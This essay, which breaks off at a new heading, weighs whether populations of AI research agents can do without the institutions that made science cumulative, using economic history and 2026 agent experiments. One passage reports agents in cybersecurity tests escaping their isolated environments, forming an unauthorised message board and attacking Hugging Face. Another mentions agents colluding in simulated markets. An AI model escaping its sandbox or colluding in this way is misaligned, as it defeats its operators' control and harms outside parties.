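# Can AI research agents replace the institutions that made science cumulative?

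## What made science cumulative, and what research agents are

Research is cumulative when later results use and improve earlier ones, so that knowledge grows instead of being lost or having to be rediscovered. Historians connect the rise of cumulative science in Europe, from the seventeenth century on, with a set of institutions, meaning lasting rules, roles and habits that shape what researchers do. These included networks of correspondents, learned societies, journals, encyclopedias, and the custom of publishing a discovery in return for credit. AI systems called research agents now do research too, sometimes thousands at once, and much faster than journals and societies work. Some people who work with them think that agents can do without scientific institutions. Others want to design new institutions for the agents, and still others hold that human institutions must keep the final judgement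 on what agents produce.

Producing many results does not make research cumulative. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe agents that within weeks produced material for 45 potential papers in five theoretical fields. The two researchers estimate that reviewing it all would take them months. Until someone has checked that material and later work has drawn on it, nobody can say how much it adds to knowledge.

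A single breakthrough is not enough to make science cumulative either. In 1786 three leading French scientists, Monge, Berthollet and Vandermonde, established the chemical properties of steel, but steelmakers gained nothing from it for years. In *The Market for Ideas and the Origins of Economic Growth*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) quotes a description of their paper as "incomprehensible except to those who already knew how to make steel". Mokyr's own test for whether knowledge is cumulative is whether a society has some mechanism that preserves the ideas it has accepted and passes them on. Without one, each generation will have to rediscover some knowledge and will lose some for good.

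### From letters to journals

The earliest of the institutions was a network that scholars called the Republic of Letters, using "letters" to mean learning. The legal scholar Michael Madison, in *The Republic of Letters and the Origins of Scientific Knowledge Commons*, dates it roughly from the middle of the sixteenth century to the middle of the eighteenth. Its members sent their observations and arguments across borders in letters, books and pamphlets. They included Newton, Leibniz and Linnaeus, along with thousands of people who left little behind except their correspondence. The network had no headquarters or membership list, and its members all understood its rules but didn't enforce them very well. Madison still counts it as an institution because it fits the economist Douglass North's definition of institutions as rules of the game that people devise and that shape how they behave.

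The network's reach across borders mattered. Mokyr argues that Europe's political division helped new ideas, since a thinker in trouble with one ruler could usually find protection from another. But division alone would also have split the audience into small groups. Nearly all the work of a discovery comes before publication, so a small audience means little reward for it. Mokyr draws two curves, one for how many ideas persecution permits and one for how many the audience rewards. As fragmentation increases, the first rises and the second falls, and the lower one determines how many ideas appear. A community of readers that spanned the states raised the second curve and left the first unchanged.

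The Royal Society of London began as a group of gentlemen who met weekly to discuss natural philosophy, as the study of nature was then called, and to try experiments. It received royal charters in 1662 and 1663. Its secretary, Henry Oldenburg, handled its correspondence without pay. In 1664 he thought of selling a handwritten newsletter for six to ten pounds a year, but he seems to have found few takers. That November he received a letter from Paris asking him to supply English news to a new printed periodical, the *Journal des Sçavans*, which appeared in January 1665. Two months later Oldenburg published his own periodical, the *Philosophical Transactions*.

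The first issue ran to sixteen pages. Fyfe, Moxham and colleagues (2022) traced its ten items in *A History of Scientific Journals* and found that seven came from abroad and five drew wholly or partly on material already in print. Only one, Robert Hooke's observation of a spot on Jupiter, came from the Royal Society's own work. Oldenburg was running a fragile news service. War with the Dutch disrupted his foreign mail, and in the summer of 1667 he was imprisoned in the Tower of London on suspicion of espionage.

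Fyfe and colleagues think the popular story about *Philosophical Transactions* is wrong in almost every respect that matters. In that story, which the president of the Royal Society repeated in 2015, the journal established the four principles of scientific publishing (registration, verification, dissemination and archiving) and little has changed since. But discoverers registered their claims elsewhere, and nobody reviewed papers before Oldenburg printed them. His first issue included a report on pendulum watches at sea, relying partly on an account by Robert Holmes that the historians call "extravagantly falsified". The Society took over the journal only in 1752 and handed editorial decisions to a Committee of Papers. Peer review became systematic by the middle of the nineteenth century, according to the University of St Andrews' *History of Philosophical Transactions*, so the world's longest-running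 scientific journal published for well over a century without the procedure that most scientists now regard as its main purpose.

Journals also did a poor job of conveying tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to write down and usually passes through practice and personal contact. Enlightenment compilers tried to record some of it in works such as Diderot and d'Alembert's *Encyclopédie* and the French academy's descriptions of the trades, which filled 80 volumes and more than thirteen thousand pages (Mokyr, 2024, *Culture vs Institutions in the Great Enrichment*). Much of the rest spread only through travelling artisans and apprentices.

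Provincial societies let manufacturers meet natural philosophers and ask them questions. These societies included the Lunar Society, the Manchester Literary and Philosophical Society and many less famous clubs. They had few links with one another at first. Nearly every letter within England had to pass through London until a postal employee named Ralph Allen organised direct routes.

### Why cheap access to knowledge mattered

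Mokyr shared the 2025 economics prize in memory of Alfred Nobel for his explanation of what these institutions did. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, on its page *Joel Mokyr*, cited him "for having identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress". His account begins by distinguishing propositional knowledge, which describes regularities in nature and explains why something works, from prescriptive knowledge, which consists of instructions, drawings or recipes for making it work (Nobel Prize, 2025, summary for general readers).

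Science and technology can each advance the other. Mokyr's Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), gives an example that starts with Torricelli's discovery of atmospheric pressure in 1643. Otto von Guericke then built a vacuum pump, and by 1707 Denis Papin had a model steam engine. Technology also helped science. Joseph Jackson Lister's improved microscope lens of 1830 removed the blur and false colour of earlier instruments, so biologists could see bacteria clearly.

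The loop stalls if the people on one side cannot get at what the people on the other side know. Mokyr (2005), in *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, calls the obstacle access cost, the marginal cost of acquiring knowledge that someone else already has. He splits it into four parts:

1. finding out that anybody has the knowledge at all;
2. finding out who can supply it most cheaply;
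3. acquiring it, whether by reading an article, visiting a workshop or hiring an expert;
4. verifying it, which includes learning how far the experts agree and how sure they are.

When these costs fall, a producer can copy the best technique in use, and an inventor can recombine known techniques without first reinventing them. People can also learn why a technique works, which spares them dead ends such as perpetual motion and makes possible the long run of small improvements that turns one invention into an industry. Technology lowers only some of the costs. Mokyr remarks that if printing alone had been decisive, the Industrial Revolution might have come in the sixteenth century. Discoverers also had to be willing to share, and readers needed some reason to trust what they read.

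He describes the arrangement as a market for ideas, in which sellers try to persuade, buyers choose among competing claims, and sellers are rewarded mostly with reputation. In his view, such a market works well if it tends towards consensus, preserves the claims it selects, and leaves every claim open to challenge. The last two requirements conflict, because preserved knowledge easily becomes orthodoxy. Phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things gave off, had passed the tests of its day. Lavoisier and his followers still overturned it by experiment, against stubborn resistance.

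Good institutions could not supply knowledge that did not exist. As late as 1790, the best chemists in Europe could not tell a dyer why his colours faded. Mokyr also grants that scientific discoveries contributed little directly to the early Industrial Revolution, so his argument depends on what institutions made possible over a century or more. Statistical tests are needed to judge whether institutions caused that progress or only developed alongside it.

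### Five functions

The history of the *Transactions* shows that an institution's name can misrepresent its purpose, so it is safer to ask what each institution did for research. Five functions cover most of the history above.

- *Transmission* carries a result to those who can use it and keeps it available to later researchers. Bernard de Bélidor's four-volume French treatise on hydraulic engineering put a good deal of craft knowledge on paper, and the British engineers Smeaton, Rennie and Telford all owned copies.
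- *Certification* checks a result and marks it as one that others may rely on, as the Royal Society's referees did from the nineteenth century.
- *Disclosure* makes a result public, and it includes the rewards that lead a discoverer to do so. The main reward was priority, the credit for being first to make a discovery public, and Newton and Leibniz fought bitterly over it in the case of calculus.
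- *Division of labour* spreads researchers over competing questions and approaches. Francis Bacon imagined a research academy in which teams of specialists collected data and experimented while a higher group distilled general laws, and the Royal Society's founders took their first aims from him.
- *Accountability* means that identifiable people must answer for a piece of research and that others can sanction them. A natural philosopher whom colleagues exposed as a plagiarist or charlatan stood to lose his reputation, though Mokyr is careful to say that this held "at least in theory".

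One institution can serve several of these functions. Fyfe and colleagues list eleven things that people have used the *Transactions* for, though never all at once, from circulating news and accrediting claims to building careers and making its owner money. Several institutions can also share a function. Referees certify results, and so do rivals who repeat an experiment. Mokyr borrows the philosopher Michael Polanyi's picture of a chain in which each scientist's neighbours can check his work, and their neighbours can check theirs, which gives outsiders grounds to trust the whole.

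Agents may have no use for a familiar form, such as the printed journal, and still need the functions it served. But some habits of modern journals are leftovers that agents may not need. For example, scientific authors go unpaid because eighteenth-century gentlemen presented their observations to the Royal Society as gifts, and agents have no obvious reason to keep that custom.

### What a research agent is

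A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce more text. A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and can plan, carry out and report research with little human help. On each pass, the model reads the record so far and picks an action, such as searching the literature or running a program, and the result is added to the record as text. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, such an agent must search the literature, form hypotheses, design and run experiments in code, analyse the data and write the report. It must also detect when an experiment has failed and try again.

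The software around the model, called a harness, runs the loop and supplies the tools. Experimenters still have to arrange a lot by hand. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test on open scientific problems, gave agents internet access and room for a million tokens of text, a token being roughly three quarters of a word. In early trials the agents often stopped before they had a complete submission, so the experimenters restarted each one until it judged its work finished. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave each agent a virtual computer, a deadline and access to AI reviewing tools. At the deadline, the agents handed in drafts that their self-review rated "Weak Reject", with a list of what they would do given more time. The experimenters then gave them another 24 hours.

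An agent population is many research agents working at the same time, with or without rules for how they interact. It can work with very little structure. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave their agents a scope that could be as wide as a whole field, a collection of papers and the necessary software, and told them to keep going. The agents chose the problems and started more agents to help. A new agent with no memory of the work had to review every result. The whole system ran on one machine with subscriptions costing 800 dollars a month, although the same usage at metered prices would have cost more than 15,000 dollars in the first four weeks.

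Other runs have been far larger. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had worked for 88 hours and proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The proof assistant Lean, software that checks every step of a formal proof, confirmed the argument. Writing the argument in formal terms and checking it took another 17 hours.

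*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) distinguishes four ways to organise research agents. A pipeline takes one project through a fixed sequence of stages. Under a planner, one agent decides what all the others do. In a swarm, agents share an environment but have no institutions. In a society, which the paper proposes, agents keep lasting identities and memories, share a library, and follow explicit rules for funding and review.

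However they are arranged, agents differ from human researchers in ways that affect all five functions. Operators can copy an agent, and the copy has everything the original gained from training, as well as the same blind spots. Eighteenth-century craft skill, by contrast, travelled only as fast as the people who had it, and each apprentice took years to train. Copies can also run in parallel. If all ten thousand agents in the OpenAI run worked for the full 88 hours, they did about a century of continuous labour in total.

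Operators choose what an agent remembers from one session to the next. It starts each session with only its training and the text they give it, and it can read only a limited amount at once. Operators can give it the notes of every other agent in the population, or withhold them all, as Gusev and Bernal Neira did with their reviewers, whereas no editor can make a human referee forget a conversation with the author.

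Agents are also easy to replace. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the earliest of Gusev and Bernal Neira's runs, became public in July 2026. Its successor came out eight weeks later and soon did most of the work. Unlike a member of the Republic of Letters, an agent has no lifelong reputation to protect unless someone builds one for it. Asaria and colleagues attempt roughly this by giving agents permanent identities and public records.

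In his Nobel lecture, Mokyr called AI a "fabulous" research assistant, the latest in a line of scientific instruments going back to the telescope. He worried that institutions, which had usually adapted to new technology, but slowly, might not adapt in time. Agents that do the research themselves raise the more specific questions of which of the five functions a population of agents still needs an institution for, and whether that institution must include people.

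For transmission, a shared store lets agents acquire results with almost no effort, but somebody has to show that they find what is in it and build on it. Certification depends on whether a check by a near-copy of the author is worth much, and on what to do about results that no proof assistant can test. Agents don't need fame, so the question about disclosure is whether the companies that run them will publish results they may profit from keeping secret. On the division of labour, ten thousand agents could try ten thousand approaches, or they could settle on one before anybody has properly tested the rest. It is also unclear who is responsible if someone relies on a result that no person has read and it turns out to be wrong.

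## The view that agents can do without science's institutions

Scientific institutions made up for the limits of human researchers. Scholars read slowly, so editors and encyclopedists sorted and condensed what others had written. They died, so libraries kept their results and teachers spent years passing on their skills. They could not read one another's minds, so they wrote letters and papers. They were rivals, and few would have given a discovery away without a reward such as credit for being first.

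Research agents lack some of these limits and have the others to a smaller degree. If the institutions existed only because of the limits, then a population of agents can serve the same functions inside one system and doesn't need journals or societies. This argument from human limits fits much of Mokyr's history, since what he calls access cost is largely the difficulty of passing knowledge from one person to another.

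The people closest to this view each defend a part of it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that AIs should be able to pool knowledge better than people do, though he was writing about companies. Gusev and Bernal Neira found that their agents did more research once left unsupervised, but they want research institutions to adapt and do not propose abolishing them. OpenAI and Anthropic have supplied the most impressive examples.

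### Copying, merging and sharing

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Patel imagines a company in which AIs do every job, including management. He assumes these AIs can do basically anything a person can. He argues that most people who think about that future ask how clever each AI will be and overlook what being digital lets AIs do together.

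The simplest advantage is copying. Google could run a million copies of its best engineer, each with the original's skills, judgement and tacit knowledge. The Enlightenment compilers needed 80 volumes to record part of the craftsmen's know-how, whereas a copied agent would keep all of its own. Because a company can spread the cost of training over thousands of copies, it could sensibly pay to give one model the equivalent of a doctorate in every relevant field. It could also copy whole teams that worked well together.

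Patel goes further and describes merging, in which a central model keeps sending out specialised copies and reabsorbing what they learn. It might do so through written summaries, the models' internal representations, or direct edits to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. People can't do this because "biological brains don't allow information to be copy-pasted". Patel suspects that this is why top achievers in many fields are getting older, and why it helps to gather talented people in the same few cities. He expects AI firms to have "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

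Operators already copy agents routinely, and agents already start sub-agents. Merging agents' weights is much more speculative, and Patel gave only 25% odds that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work. In a footnote, he suggests that AIs may have reason to keep exchanging discrete symbols, because having to compress a thought helps turn it into an insight. Writing a paper often does the same for its author, so perfect sharing might lose this side benefit of publication.

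Agents can currently pool what they learn in a shared record. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a system in which agents read an account of all the experiments so far and form teams around promising hypotheses. They criticise one another's proposals before spending computing time on them, and they report failures, which human journals seldom print, as well as successes. When the task was to speed up the training of a language model, the system reached its target 1.9 times as fast as an earlier agent working alone. Starting from an already optimised setup, it found seven more improvements, while the lone agent found none. The two systems differ in several ways, so these results do not show how much shared memory contributed. They suggest, however, that agents can coordinate research without a central planner.

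Large populations of agents can also divide up material that no person could get through. *No. 032*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science (Torres, 2026), describes a study of a whole-brain atlas made with Perturb-seq, which disturbs individual genes and records how single cells respond. Thousands of agents each analysed one part of the atlas. They finished in minutes what the researchers estimate would have taken people months, and in a blind comparison experts preferred the group's interpretation to a single agent's.

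The argument from human limits applies most directly to transmission and the division of labour. It is harder to apply to certification, because a system that spreads every insight perfectly will spread mistakes just as well. Patel recognises this problem and, following the essayist Gwern Branwen, says that a firm's internal planning must be checked by a "slower but unbiased outer feedback loop", which for a company is profit and loss. Researchers have such a loop when a proof assistant can check a theorem or a laboratory can run an experiment. Much theoretical and interpretive work has neither, and the argument is weakest there, because outside criticism guards against error as well as making up for slow reading.

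Rivalry also persists in Patel's account. If anyone can buy the equivalent of a brilliant engineer, a company's remaining advantage is the knowledge and data its competitors lack, and Patel expects intellectual property to become more valuable. Copies of one model inside a company may have no reason to hide anything from each other, but the company would have strong reasons to publish less. Patel also expects shareholders to find it harder to hold an AI-run firm to account, because its AIs would know everything about it and the shareholders roughly nothing.

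### An experiment with almost no supervision

Gusev and Bernal Neira started 2026 believing the opposite, that for a long time a person would have to supply the ideas and judgement while AI supplied speed and breadth. They built several generations of tools on that assumption. With each one, they directed the research, pointed the AI to the literature and checked every result before the work moved on. None of the tools got far enough for them to judge it.

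Two events over the summer changed their minds. In July OpenAI disclosed that agents in its internal cybersecurity tests had exploited a service they could reach from their isolated test environments. The agents used it to get onto the internet and turned it into an unauthorised message board. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a serious security incident, but it was also several days of coordinated work that nobody had organised, and the two researchers wondered what such agents would do with a scientific problem.

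In August Anthropic reported a partial answer. A staff member with no mathematical training had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which says where certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers lie. Claude raised the proportion of those zeros known to lie where the hypothesis says from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, but did not prove the hypothesis. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that the model generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty sub-agents.

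So they reduced their own method to a scope, some papers, software and a fresh agent to review each result. The agents had a standing instruction to make real, correct, useful progress and not to stop. The method had no workflow software or approval steps, only a few files of housekeeping instructions. The agents could fetch more papers themselves and had to verify their work by proof or computation where possible.

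This version produced results within a day. Over the following weeks the agents wrote research notes, paper drafts, code and formal proofs on subjects from optimisation theory to thermodynamics. In one further area they proposed laboratory experiments, which nobody has yet run. Gusev and Bernal Neira have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, and Lean has verified several results. They do not claim that everything is correct or new, and they have released the output unedited, as it stood on 25 September, so that others can check it.

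The unchecked part could be much worse than the checked part. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite another 2026 project, in which a partly automated search of 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős produced 212 candidate solutions. Graders assessed 200 of them and judged 63 correct but only 13 meaningful. Most of those 13 were rediscoveries. Agents that rediscover known results without noticing are failing to build on earlier work, which is what makes research cumulative.

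The two researchers' conclusion about their tools is better supported. They concluded that the structure they had added "was mostly in the way" and that their involvement mainly made agents stop and wait. They liken this to what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson, that simple methods that use more computing power tend to beat carefully designed ones. But they compared one informal procedure only with their own earlier software, not with a journal, a society or a well-run laboratory. They also kept one rule familiar to any editor, that somebody other than the author reviews the work. This is good evidence that agents can produce research with far less supervision than the two had expected, but weaker evidence that agents can do without institutions, because nobody outside the system has yet assessed most of the output.

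### How agents produced the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs

The OpenAI run on the Navier–Stokes equations is the clearest case of a large group of agents solving a famous problem quickly. Its ten thousand agents used an internal model and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words. By an outside estimate, an ordinary customer would have paid several million to about ten million dollars for that much use, while the computing cost OpenAI about one million. The report is 166 pages long.

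No journal or learned society had to approve anything between the start of the run and the finished proof. But people were still involved. Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on 20 November.

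The problem in Williams's title was the Riemann hypothesis. On the same day, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. He played a much larger part than the staff member who typed the August prompt. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a note in which Alpöge says he had Claude combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified case. He then steered Claude to the right analogue of that case in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

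The argument is based on a method that Stepanov used to prove a related statement about curves over finite number systems. Stepanov's method relies on polynomials that vanish many times at the same point, a property called multiplicity, which has no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry certain highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another. For a sum over primes of length *X*, the chain would be about √*X* long. Alpöge thought that this one line would astonish other mathematicians.

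Alpöge released no conventional paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes an archive of about 17 million lines of uncommented Lean code, containing around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge also drafted a prose version with Claude, which was over 250,000 pages long, and chose not to publish it. He says he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

Certification took about a day. Volunteers compiled the code and ran it through several independently written checkers. On 21 November the communities that maintain Lean and its shared mathematical library, Mathlib, declared their "full confidence" in the proof. In a few weeks, one mathematician and an AI system had settled a question open since 1859, and others could rely on the result although no referee had read it.

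Both proofs bypassed the journals, but they support the argument from human limits to different degrees. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI, the Riemann proof seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it, unlike other recent AI results. A checker can establish that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but outside volunteers also had to read Mathlib's definitions to make sure that the statement was the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it. These volunteers belong to a community with a shared library and settled ways of checking proofs. Alpöge therefore still relied on an institution, though a very new one that works much faster than a journal.

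### Whether one inheritance is enough

The model behind each of these runs had learned from a vast amount of human writing, and the agents could draw on a literature that journals and libraries had built over centuries. The results often relied on specific earlier work too. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach behind the Navier–Stokes proof, though credit for the later steps is disputed. Anthropic says that its August result drew on decades of earlier research. Mathlib is the only direct dependency of Alpöge's code, according to the community statement in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), but many people built Mathlib using definitions they had agreed on.

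A defender of the view can grant all this and reply that agents need to inherit the literature only once. Newton used Greek geometry long after the schools that produced it had closed. Once a model has learned what people know, operators can copy it as often as they like, and the copies can add their own results to a shared store. On this reply, institutions were necessary to build up the knowledge that agents inherit, but are no longer needed.

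The reply has some force in mathematics, where a theorem stays true and Lean can check new proofs that build on it. It is weaker where knowledge depends on new measurements or on know-how that was never written down, since a model can't copy a skill it never acquired. The Riemann proof also appears to have drawn on recent work as well as older mathematics. Alpöge's timeline of the work begins on 6 October 2026 with a result that OpenAI announced that day, and it ends less than six weeks later. If the proof built on that result, as the timeline suggests, then one company's decision to publish helped a researcher at its competitor, much as letters between scientists in different cities once did.

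That sort of exchange doesn't need a printed journal, but somebody must make the result public. The reply would be much stronger if agents kept making discoveries that built on their own earlier ones, without access to new human work or other laboratories' published results. OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours and Gusev and Bernal Neira's for weeks, which is too short to tell whether agents can keep producing new knowledge or are just quickly exploiting existing knowledge.

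## The view that agents need institutions designed for them

The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident soon had separate workstreams, cryptographic signatures and a member who assigned tasks, although nobody had designed these for them. Asaria and colleagues start from this observation and argue that a large population of agents will develop some organisation even if its designers don't provide any, so the designers should provide it. Their own design borrows the institutions of human science, including laboratories, grants, peer review and conferences.

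The premise is plausible, but the main evidence for it is one incident in which agents were trying to beat a test. It also doesn't imply that a designed organisation will displace the improvised one. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, notes that what people in organisations do often drifts away from the formal rules, and he expects agents to develop informal conventions and hierarchies too. The better reason for design is that people can inspect and change rules they wrote themselves much more easily than rules that agents made up among themselves.

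The idea is older than language models. In *The Scientific Community Metaphor*, Kornfeld and Hewitt (1981) argued that scientific research succeeds because many researchers work at once (concurrency) and pursue competing views (pluralism). They developed a variant of a programming language called Ether so that programs could imitate some of this. Computer scientists of the period also devised the contract net, in which one program announces a task and others bid for it. Asaria and colleagues think people who build agents from language models have largely neglected this work.

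### Why simpler arrangements may fail at scale

A pipeline can take one project through to a paper, but it provides no way to decide which of a thousand possible projects should get computing time.

A planner could make that decision only if it knew in advance which questions would be productive. Asaria and colleagues draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek and on Polanyi, who held that such knowledge is scattered among many people. The argument is weaker for agents than for people, because a planner can read as many of the other agents' notes as fit into its working memory. But it still can't know whether an untested idea will work, because nobody knows that yet.

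With neither a planner nor institutions, the agents in a swarm duplicate one another's work and crowd into the same few approaches. In a study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto that Asaria and colleagues cite, about 95% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were duplicates. But the agents in Gao, Fang and Zitnik's system, which had no planner, formed teams around a shared record and outperformed a lone agent, so good records may prevent some of the waste.

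These objections apply to populations that have to choose their own questions, but have little bearing on ten thousand agents all trying to prove one theorem, as in the Navier–Stokes run. Asaria and colleagues themselves use a pipeline inside each project, once a proposal has fixed the question.

### How Research City works

The basic unit of their system, Research City, is the principal investigator. In science this is a person who leads a research group, but here it is a lasting agent with its own identity, research approach, risk tolerance and role. Mavericks propose unusual work that may well fail, followers extend lines of research that already show results, and skeptics try to replicate or refute others' findings. Principal investigators belong to labs, each with a short mandate. The only scarce resource is a shared pool of credit, counted in dollars of computing.

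A human governor, the mayor, starts each round of funding, which has four steps:

1. The mayor issues a call for proposals with a brief, a budget and a time horizon, and chooses which labs receive it.
2. Every principal investigator in those labs decides independently whether to propose a project or decline. An agent that declines must write a full argument against doing the work. The city keeps these arguments, so the mayor learns what the population thought of the call.
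3. Three AI judges score each proposal separately. One asks whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether it is a bet worth taking.
4. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants within the call's budget, and unspent credit goes back to the pool.

A successful principal investigator then directs about a hundred agents and delivers a report that gives the origin of every number. A library keeps all the funded projects and their papers. From time to time the principal investigators hold a conference to present results and read one another's work, and the next proposals cite the conference papers. The conferences are spaced apart so that labs can test different approaches before everybody can see which one is ahead.

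The three judges work before the research starts, so they resemble a grant committee more than a journal's referees. The skeptics do most of the certifying of results. They compete for credit like everyone else, and they never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. The city records their negative results as contributions, which human journals don't usually do.

The mayor controls four things: the calls, the choice of labs to invite, the review, and the size of the pool. In the review, the mayor sets the instructions for the judges and can also grade proposals alongside them. The mayor may pursue one broad aim over several calls but never tells a principal investigator what to work on. The first three controls consist of text that agents could in principle rewrite, so Asaria and colleagues regard the pool as the natural point of human control.

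Asaria and colleagues prefer to govern agents' behavior with enforced rules rather than written instructions. They cite an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues on simulated markets, in which enforced rules reduced severe collusion among agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a ban written into the agents' prompts made no reliable difference.

They also give each principal investigator the purpose of advancing its field rather than a target to hit. They reason that an agent with a target may sacrifice everything the target leaves out. In one test, they asked a group to prove tighter bounds on a quantity in combinatorics, with proofs that could be checked by hand. Only computer searches had bounded the quantity before. The group found no such proofs, said so, and explained where each technique had stalled. That is encouraging, but it is one case, and no group with an ordinary target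 attempted the same task.

### The first results and the missing comparison

About ten thousand agents have done research in Research City since it began. The labs have filed roughly 150 proposals, and a few tens of them became projects. No human had to act between the opening of a call for proposals and the first reports.

The mayor began with a single direction, to improve pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a vast amount of text. The mayor did not specify a technique. After reading the literature, the labs settled on growth, training a small model and then enlarging it instead of training a large one from scratch. One lab measured a small gain but could not say whether the computation used to train the small model should be included in the total. Another found that its conclusion about the amount of computation needed depended on how it was counted.

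A lab not involved in this work then proposed to rebuild the whole training process and count the small model's training as part of the grown model's. It reported that, even with this training included, growth won by more than twice the margin found in the earlier paper. The grown model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 17% lower than that of the same model trained from scratch. The lab estimated that growth reached that quality with about 30% less computing. Luck in individual runs is unlikely to explain the gap, since three runs from scratch differed from one another by almost a hundred times less.

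Several labs that never exchanged messages have tested the same claim and do not all agree, so the 30% figure is still disputed within the community that produced it. The mayor has opened another call to settle the matter, and nobody outside the community has reviewed the papers yet. The disagreement suggests that the labs were not just copying one another's conclusions.

The order of events is more relevant to cumulative research than the figure is. One lab left a question open, and another took it up with a better test. But the mayor, a human, helped connect them by writing the later calls in response to the labs' papers. Asaria and colleagues suspect that a planner would have needed to spot the accounting problem beforehand, whereas their society only had to fund the lab that pointed it out. This seems too hard on planners, who could have read the question in the first lab's paper.

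Asaria and colleagues have not yet made the direct comparison needed to show whether the institutions helped. They plan to give a swarm and a planner the same calls and credit, then compare the quality of the papers, the variety of the funded work and the results per dollar.

They also have a commercial interest in the outcome, because Research City runs on Primus, an automated research tool from Transformer Lab, the start-up where they work. BetaKit's *Transformer Lab wants to automate research with new AI tool Primus* reports that the team of four says it produced 30 "Masters to PhD-level" papers in 30 days. The company did not explain how it had assessed their level.

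*Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller comparison, in which 16 agents had data on three kinds of cancer and 40 rounds to find something new. The agents could look up one another's expertise, invite collaborators and search an archive of accepted papers. Two agents reviewed each paper without knowing who had written it, and a further agent ranked related papers against one another. About half the papers in each round entered the archive.

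A second set of agents had the same computing budget but worked alone, without the archive or the directory of colleagues. An expert in the field rated the 25 top-ranked findings from each set and judged those from the connected agents more novel and better. Nearly half of the isolated agents' findings were near-duplicates, which Liu and colleagues had to filter out to get 25 distinct ones. The connected agents' top 25 contained no duplicates.

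Agents that can't see one another's work are bound to repeat some of it. The result is therefore evidence for shared records and contact over isolation, but weaker evidence on whether agents need peer review or reputations. A swarm with a shared notebook might have done as well. The experiment also covered a single field and used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Its findings are hypotheses that no laboratory has tested.

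### A test against central coordination

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) compared a designed community with centrally coordinated systems. Their environment, Station, holds six agents built on models from three companies. The agents choose their own research directions, run experiments, send mail and post on a public forum. They can also publish papers in an archive if an AI reviewer accepts the papers. Each agent is cut off from the others for its first 20 turns and leaves after at most 150. A successor can inherit its notes.

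Du and Chung gave the agents the research question and experimental materials from each of three recent machine learning conference papers, but withheld the findings and switched off web access. They had already divided each paper's main findings into ten to twelve parts. They counted a part as recovered only if the final report stated it and backed it with evidence.

Station recovered 62.7% of the withheld findings on average. Codex Multiagent-v2, an OpenAI system in which a root agent hands out tasks to sub-agents, recovered 15.4%. AI Scientist-v2, which runs its experiments as a centrally controlled search, recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on the model.

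Greater effort does not explain the gap. The rival systems had at least as much time for experiments as Station had on average. Station's agents wrote more text over a full run than the Codex agents, but after 100 of the 300 turns, when they had written roughly as much as the Codex agents wrote in a full run, they had already recovered 61.2%. One of the three papers appeared in April 2025, so it may have been in the training data of some of the models. However, the rival systems used the same models and recovered little of that paper.

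It is less clear which part of Station made the difference. Du and Chung added two mechanisms for this study. One is a supervisor, an agent that makes the others commit to a research direction for at least 60 turns but may not suggest directions itself. The other is a periodic reflection, in which each agent must review its own work as an outside human expert would. When Du and Chung removed both mechanisms and repeated one of the three tasks, recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%.

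Du and Chung left the shared archive in place, along with the mail and the forum. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the agents gained from reading one another's papers, which is what matters most for cumulative research. Even without the supervisor and the reflection, Station was far ahead of Codex, which scored 6.1% on the same task. Most of the lead must come from something else, possibly the archive, the freedom to choose directions or the mixture of models, since Codex used only OpenAI's. Du and Chung decline to attribute the gains to decentralisation, because the systems differed in both their models and their workflows.

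The agents' choice of questions was still poor by human standards. An author of one of the original papers rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5. Many focused on details that would reveal little about the main question.

### Rules written for agents

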